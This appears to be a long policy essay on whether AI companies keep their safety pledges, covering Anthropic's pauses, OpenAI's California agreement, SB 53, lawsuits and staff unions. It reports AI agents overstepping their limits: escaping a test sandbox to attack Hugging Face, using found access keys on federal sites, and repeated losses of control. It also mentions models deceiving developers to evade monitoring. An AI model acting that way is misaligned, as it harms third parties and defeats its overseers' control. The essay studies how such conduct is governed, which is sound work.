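The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Its views affect the grades. Companies are graded partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe, and on whether they answered the institute's questionnaire. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, which lets customers build in their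 own safety controls.

These objections weaken the letter grades more than they do the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of a framework. The Anthropic case is the clearest because the company published its reasons.

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic did keep its promise about biological and chemical weapons. Its 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that might help people make them. In May 2025 the company put these safeguards in place as a precaution, before it was sure that its models had crossed the threshold. They include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The third version of the policy commits Anthropic to maintain or improve these protections whatever its competitors do.

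This promise was specific, and Anthropic made it before it knew what keeping it would cost. No outsider could have punished the company for breaking it. But Anthropic says it could afford the safeguards, so the episode is little evidence of what it would do if a safeguard threatened its competitive position.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a harder test because the Pentagon had power over the company and wanted it to give up its own rule. Anthropic bars the use of its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and lost the contract.

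Even so, a company may struggle to find out whether a customer has respected its limits. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

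### From company policy to law

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would copy its policy and that legislators would learn from it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by March 2026 Williams and Freund had counted 11 companies that followed Anthropic. They and Anthropic both credit these frameworks with shaping the first laws on the most capable models, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws require developers, in different ways, to publish or maintain plans for managing catastrophic risks.

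Trade associations usually write codes to prevent legislation, as the American chemical industry did. A code can also make legislation easier. Legislators can adapt wording that companies have already tried out, and a company that has published a framework for years can hardly claim that writing one is impossible. Such a company may even support the law, because its rivals would then bear a cost that it already pays.

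Suppose that writing and following a framework costs each company $20 million a year. If three companies do this voluntarily and three don't, each of the first three spends $20 million a year more than the others on it. A law that applies to all six removes this disadvantage without raising the first three's costs.

But a law that copies existing practice may change little at the companies that inspired it. If the law requires a framework but lets the company choose the thresholds, the company can loosen them and still comply. The frameworks' spread into law is therefore good evidence that unilateral codes can outlast the goodwill that produced them, but only for the parts that legislators copied. Because of these laws, companies would find it much harder to stop publishing a framework than to abandon the promise to pause.

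### Pauses that nobody could require

In 2026 companies that had weakened their promises to pause began to pause anyway. OpenAI first did so after its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this pause to July. ABC News reported it on August 18 in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

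On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on federal websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. At the Department of Education, agents had found developers' access keys and used them to collect data, though all of it was public. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Within hours of the disclosure, OpenAI again halted training of its most advanced models. The second pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

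Shortly before training resumed, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company was concerned about unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race, and they are evidence that the company will sometimes hold back. It had political reasons to do so, since members of Congress were pressing AI companies to slow down, although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and an outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise that depends on its own confidence.

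Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in early September. He called the temporary slowdowns a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of one-off decisions.

Anthropic's leaders also moved toward slowing down. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, also stopped under terms that everyone could verify. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was a "genuine call to slow down". In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the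 Frontier* (2026) that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it would begin in January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

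Anthropic argued in February that it could not promise a pause that would hold regardless of what its competitors did, yet in November it delayed training without waiting for them. These are compatible, because a company may be able to stop for six weeks but not indefinitely. Still, the delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a promise of limited length, such as a fixed waiting period before training each new model.

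The delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it will push them back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

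Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's steps, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

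Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's model. These forecasts are all highly uncertain. Lifland's group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

The estimates also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are delayed. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

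In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes these measures as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time, and still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The May 2025 safeguards fulfilled a promise that outsiders could have cited if Anthropic had broken it. The delay and the waiting period go beyond what Anthropic had promised, so it can end the experiment without breaking a promise.

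## Can governments hold AI companies to their own promises?

OpenAI is less free to drop some of its commitments than Anthropic is to end its 14-day waiting period. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California that it can't end without the state's consent, and Delaware obtained similar terms. Since January 2026 a California law has also required the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

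### The bargain over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its commercial business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan had to pass their review. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

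Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan. It proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit in charge. Jennings and Bonta then negotiated the conditions under which they would not object. Bonta described "extensive negotiations" and concessions in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

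The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. These matter most for safety:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
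- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Disputes over OpenAI's agreement with California go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. It is therefore a bargained agreement, and California is OpenAI's counterparty as well as its lawmaker. The attorney general can also watch for breaches, since senior company officials must be available to meet his office every quarter.

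The agreement is weaker than a Danish collective agreement. It names no penalty, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. It specifies who makes safety decisions but not what they must decide, and a committee that can halt a release may choose not to. The nonprofit's board may also give up the shares that let it control the company. California must receive 21 days' notice of major changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, but the agreement gives it no veto.

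The attorney general also has interests besides safety. The same document commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California and praises the jobs and tax revenue it brings. Ayres and Braithwaite would see a risk of capture here, though Bonta sued the company a year later.

Outsiders who think OpenAI has broken the terms have to ask an attorney general to act. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch is a member of the coalition.

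Other AI companies face nothing similar. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also say they exist to benefit humanity. But neither was a charity trying to restructure, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to bargain with them.

### The first year of the agreement

A group of critics who had opposed the restructuring checked each of the 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026) judged in September that OpenAI had met five and raised doubts about another five. It presumed that the company had met eight more, because nothing public suggested otherwise. The deadline for the last two had not yet passed.

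The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can see. For example, nobody outside knows what the attorneys general hear in their meetings or how OpenAI defines the "safety and security" decisions on which directors must ignore profit.

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power emerged by accident in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. Most advisory panels achieve less, and the chemical industry's Public Advisory Panel had no such power. But the testimony doesn't show why the committee wanted the delays or how much they harmed OpenAI, and a company has little reason to resist a delay that does it no harm.

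OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent director about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI behave as people intend and later advised the US government's AI testing center. The foundation said he would join the safety committee and observe the company's board without a vote. A critical *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but adds that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board.

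The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company.

OpenAI's first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by September, and later news coverage doesn't seem to mention one. If the report is late, the breach would be easy to prove and would test whether California is willing to enforce the less dramatic terms.

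### A law that enforces the company's own words

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take a very large amount of computing power to train. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't specify how strict the framework must be.

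Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law thus makes the state the enforcer of a code the company wrote on its own. It also adds state rules, such as a duty to report certain accidents and protection for employees who raise concerns.

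The penalty is small compared with the money at stake. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost the company $100 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would lose money by skipping the safeguard only if a court counted more than 100 violations. Bad publicity and a lawsuit would also cost the company money, but the penalty alone would not deter a company that cared only about money.

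The company can also change the promise. SB 53 lets it revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No one has to accept the justification, but the law does require the company to disclose a retreat, whereas the advertising networks' privacy code declined quietly.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required such a model to have special safeguards against dangers like deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them.

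OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

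The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first for working independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as a claim by critics and mentioned no official finding.

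A Danish union could take a dispute like this over a rule's meaning to arbitration, but the Midas Project has no forum for its question. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it has no such exception for breaking a framework. Even so, a court will interpret OpenAI's wording only if the attorney general sues over it.

### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

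In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's rules. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect. Not For Private Gain compared them and found the new one weaker on four points:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the "critical" danger level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
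| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | A named internal safety group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

The second document seems to show that enforceability leads firms to promise less. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to leave out anything it isn't sure it will do. Large platforms similarly cut their commitments under Europe's disinformation code before audits began.

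There are more innocent explanations. Lawyers tend to write a compliance document around what a statute requires, and the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine AI developers. OpenAI also kept its broader policy public, so critics can still hold the company to it. The evidence covers one company and relies on a comparison by its opponents. Still, the new framework appeared three months after the Midas Project treated the old one as legally binding, and anyone who wants to fine OpenAI under SB 53 may now have to argue about which document is binding.

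The gap had consequences within months. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will set out safeguards for the critical level before any model reaches it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI rated its Astra model as critical for cybersecurity in the summer before it had set out those safeguards, and devised them as it went along. It did pause some work on Astra and announced that it would revise the framework.

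A legislature can limit this kind of retreat by setting minimum content for the frameworks. If SB 53 required every framework to cover outside testing to a given standard, a company could not avoid the duty by writing "may". The state would then be enforcing its own rule, however, rather than the company's promise.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause training, began during a test of how well some of OpenAI's models could hack. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on those models escaped the isolated test environment and attacked the platform, which hosts AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI recognized that its models were involved only after Hugging Face detected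 and disclosed the attack.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the reporting requirement mostly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

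One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except during a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED reads this exception as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but that is arguable because the test was meant to measure hacking. The state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The intrusion also tested the 2025 agreement. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity by agents before the attack, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 after fixing a server that agents had crashed. These decisions concerned safety, the one area in which directors may consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings.

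On August 21 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 by covering models still in training or testing, requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthening cybersecurity rules. The company had fought an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until he had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

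Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the tougher rules OpenAI requested from California would cost smaller developers more and so protect OpenAI from them, though he added that the rules might also be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is weaker while SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but lawmakers could lower that threshold. OpenAI also has a reason to want its large competitors to bear the costs it now bears.

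### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

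The suit therefore combines two kinds of enforcement. The claim that OpenAI misled people holds the company to its own statements, much as the FTC can under its power against deception. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, so it would apply even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Bonta's office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. If that is right, the regular meetings in the 2025 agreement did not give the state the information it wanted, and the attorney general needed his law enforcement powers to ask for it.

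OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet.

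The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the nonprofit and the company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be only $400,000. It could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The other demands would hurt OpenAI more. Bonta wants it to surrender any profits from the alleged practices and a judge to order changes in how it develops models. Such an order would be harder to escape than a framework because OpenAI could not revise it without the court.

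### Other states, Brussels and Washington

Many other attorneys general have acted against OpenAI without relying on its safety framework. By June, 42 of them were investigating its treatment of users, data and children, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack and to stop that type of test until it could show it could run one safely. Their letter, sent by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), cites consumer protection and data privacy laws. In October, eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, following a suit by Florida, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026).

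All 15 signatories of the August letter are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. That makes the pressure on OpenAI less likely to fade with one election the way the pressure on the advertising networks did.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The act takes effect in 2027, so it is untested.

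The European Union relies more on its own rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company under investigation offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding. This is close to a bargained agreement, because the company then can't withdraw its promise on its own.

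On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. This was the American government's most forceful step, and it had nothing to do with a company's promises. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although an executive order that month had described the government's early access to models as voluntary.

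The FTC's inquiry deals more directly with the companies' own statements. On October 14, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Measure | What the government enforces | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 agreements with OpenAI | Terms that OpenAI negotiated | A court order, with no set penalty |
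| SB 53 | The company's own framework, plus state reporting rules | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU AI Act and its code | The EU's own duties, which the code helps companies meet | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| June 2026 export-control order | The government's own decision | Withdrawal of the models |
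| FTC inquiry | Companies' statements to consumers, plus a ban on unfair practices | None so far |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI's statements about safety, plus the law of public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, loss of profits, $2,500 per violation |

Governments have reserved their heaviest penalties for breaches of rules they wrote themselves. A company with $10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of $300 million under the European rules, while California can demand at most $1 million each time the company breaches its own safety framework.

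The federal government can also weaken state efforts. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If a military contract required a company to deploy a model in a way that its framework forbids, California might be unable to enforce the framework. The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own, and Congress has yet to agree on a national law.

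## Could staff, customers, insurers or campaigners enforce AI commitments?

Under California's law, only the attorney general can sue an AI company for breaking its own safety framework. Some other groups could still penalize a company for breaking a promise, as unions and large buyers have done in other industries. The table shows how each group does on the four tests of a counterparty.

| Group | Has a stake in the promise | Can see a breach | Can impose a cost | Is organized |
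|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Partly, but many own shares | Often | Yes, by striking or leaving | Barely |
| Large customers | Mostly in risks to themselves | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers | Only if they cover the harm | If the policy lets them inspect | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors | No, beyond their fee | As far as the company lets them | No | Yes |
| Campaign groups | Yes | Only what is public | Little | Yes |
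| Rival companies | Partly | Partly | Little | Loosely |

### What employees know and what they own

Employees know more than outsiders about how an AI company behaves because they run the tests and build the safeguards. They are also hard to replace. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google's AI unit has had no layoffs in years because it worries about losing researchers, though most of those she interviewed support a union there.

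OpenAI's staff used this power in November 2023. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff had defeated the body responsible for holding the company to its mission. Employees may have thought the dismissal unfair because the board explained it poorly, but many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares.

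Owning company shares gives even a conscientious employee a reason to hesitate before supporting a pause. If a researcher owns $5 million of her employer's stock and a long pause would cut its value by 10%, the pause would cost her $500,000. Steinhorn links the weakness of unions in technology to high pay and stock options. In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers in other jobs.

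### Resigning in protest

Without a union, employees who object can argue internally, leak information or leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate. He said researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

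Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at the company endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

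David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted the rigor of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

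Both companies slowed down in the following months, but it's hard to say how much the resignations contributed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and members of Congress were pressing for restraint.

A resignation is also a poor bargaining tool. A company that gives in to a strike gets its workers back, but one that gives in after a protest resignation usually doesn't, so it gains less by changing its conduct.

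In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he accepts that insiders have information and resources outsiders lack. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the AI race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of shipping the next model. He invites them to join groups such as LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

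If enough researchers who are hard to replace left at once, a company would suffer. A smaller departure could make the remaining staff less likely to resist. Suppose 550 of a company's 1,000 employees would vote for a union that demanded safety rules, and 450 would vote against it. If 150 of the supporters quit, as Bengio advises, the union loses 450 to 400.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. He can now help examine several companies, although METR can't penalize any of them.

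### What employees may reveal

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to managers with power to act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules could help the attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with redacted documents. But employees can only supply evidence, and the attorney general decides whether to sue.

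An employee who tells the public has less protection. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who left DeepMind over its military contracts, published an employment contract that barred staff from disparaging the company for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office over such legally binding terms. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend them. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could have lost their vested shares for criticizing it. In both cases, publicity seems to have moved the company when staff could not do so privately.

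### A union at Google DeepMind

The most serious attempt to organize staff began after Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the campaign as a bid for the first union at a leading AI developer. Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of unionizing, but other staff had not voted.

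The members wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They also wanted Google to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025. Google had made that pledge after thousands of employees, who had no union, signed a petition in 2018 and several resigned over Project Maven, a military contract that the company then abandoned. The employees could not make Google keep the pledge, and current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

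Google declined to recognize the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). If such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognize them (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

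They did so on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarizing a WIRED report, quotes a union official who accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. In early December, about 1,200 people in the London office expected a vote soon.

Even if the unions win recognition, Google may not have to discuss weapons or safety with them. The recognition request Google rejected covered "pay, hours and holiday", according to AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects, the ones British law requires an employer to negotiate after compulsory recognition. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues the unions can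 bargain only over such matters.

British collective agreements are also weaker than Danish ones, because courts don't treat them as binding contracts unless they include a written term making them binding. A union could still win a right to refuse certain work and have it written into each employee's contract.

The unions' main strength would be the threat to stop work. Their campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which employees would avoid improving products such as Gemini. Liguori argues that AI systems need continuous maintenance, so their developers couldn't withstand a strike. Nobody has tested this claim. Companies will need fewer researchers if AI takes over more of the research, which is one reason DeepMind's organizers want to act now.

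*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November, after a change in the law, Google also let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. This gives Prospect access to employees but no right to bargain for them.

### Agreements about AI in other workplaces

Unions have won binding rules on AI from employers that use it. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that followed, studios could not require writers to use AI, could not treat its output as a writer's work, and had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules requiring studios to get their consent and pay them before creating and using digital replicas of them.

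These agreements bind the studios because the studios signed them. If a studio gives a writer's job to a chatbot, the writers' union can take the studio to arbitration, but it has no claim under the agreement against the company that built the chatbot. The screenwriters reserved the right to object to AI companies training models on their scripts, but did not win a ban on it.

Danish unions and employers have a long-standing cooperation agreement that requires companies to discuss the consequences of major new technology with their staff. That can cover an algorithm that assigns shifts, but the agreement binds the employer that uses the algorithm, not the outside firm that wrote it.

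Microsoft develops AI and also owns the video game company ZeniMax, whose union reached an agreement with Microsoft on AI in 2023. ZeniMax must notify the union when AI may affect members' work and, if asked, negotiate over the effects. The agreement doesn't give the union a say in how safely Microsoft develops its models.

Writers and actors had a stake in the rules they won because AI threatened their own pay. A union of AI researchers would have to strike for people who aren't its members, such as the possible victims of a biological weapon. The DeepMind demands suggest that some employees are willing to do this, at least over military work. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American researchers worry more about AI's danger to humanity, which might lead them to organize too.

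### When the customer wants fewer limits

A large customer can punish an AI company faster than a union can, because it can stop buying. The US Department of Defense did this to Anthropic in 2026, but it was trying to remove the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

When Anthropic refused to lift them, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defense contractors to stop using its products. The order put both Anthropic's military contract and its sales to other companies at risk. Anthropic was challenging the label in court in May, according to Nolan. By then Google had agreed to allow "any lawful purpose", and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had signed similar contracts.

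The Pentagon is organized, knows at once when a supplier restricts it, and can penalize it heavily. But it used that power against a company for keeping its promise. Its defenders can reasonably argue that an elected government, rather than a private supplier, should decide which lawful uses the military needs. Either way, a party strong enough to enforce a promise can also push a company to abandon one, and it will do whichever serves its own interests.

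Private customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank will press its AI supplier about leaks of its data, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. But large buyers sometimes ask for more than self-interest requires, as Ford and General Motors did when they made their chemical suppliers obtain environmental certificates. Governments could likewise buy only from AI companies that pass a safety audit.

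### What insurers would need

An insurer has a stake in safety if it has to pay for accidents. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, and refuse to pay when they break the terms of the policy. Trout argues that insurers could make AI developers safer, but only if governments intervene.

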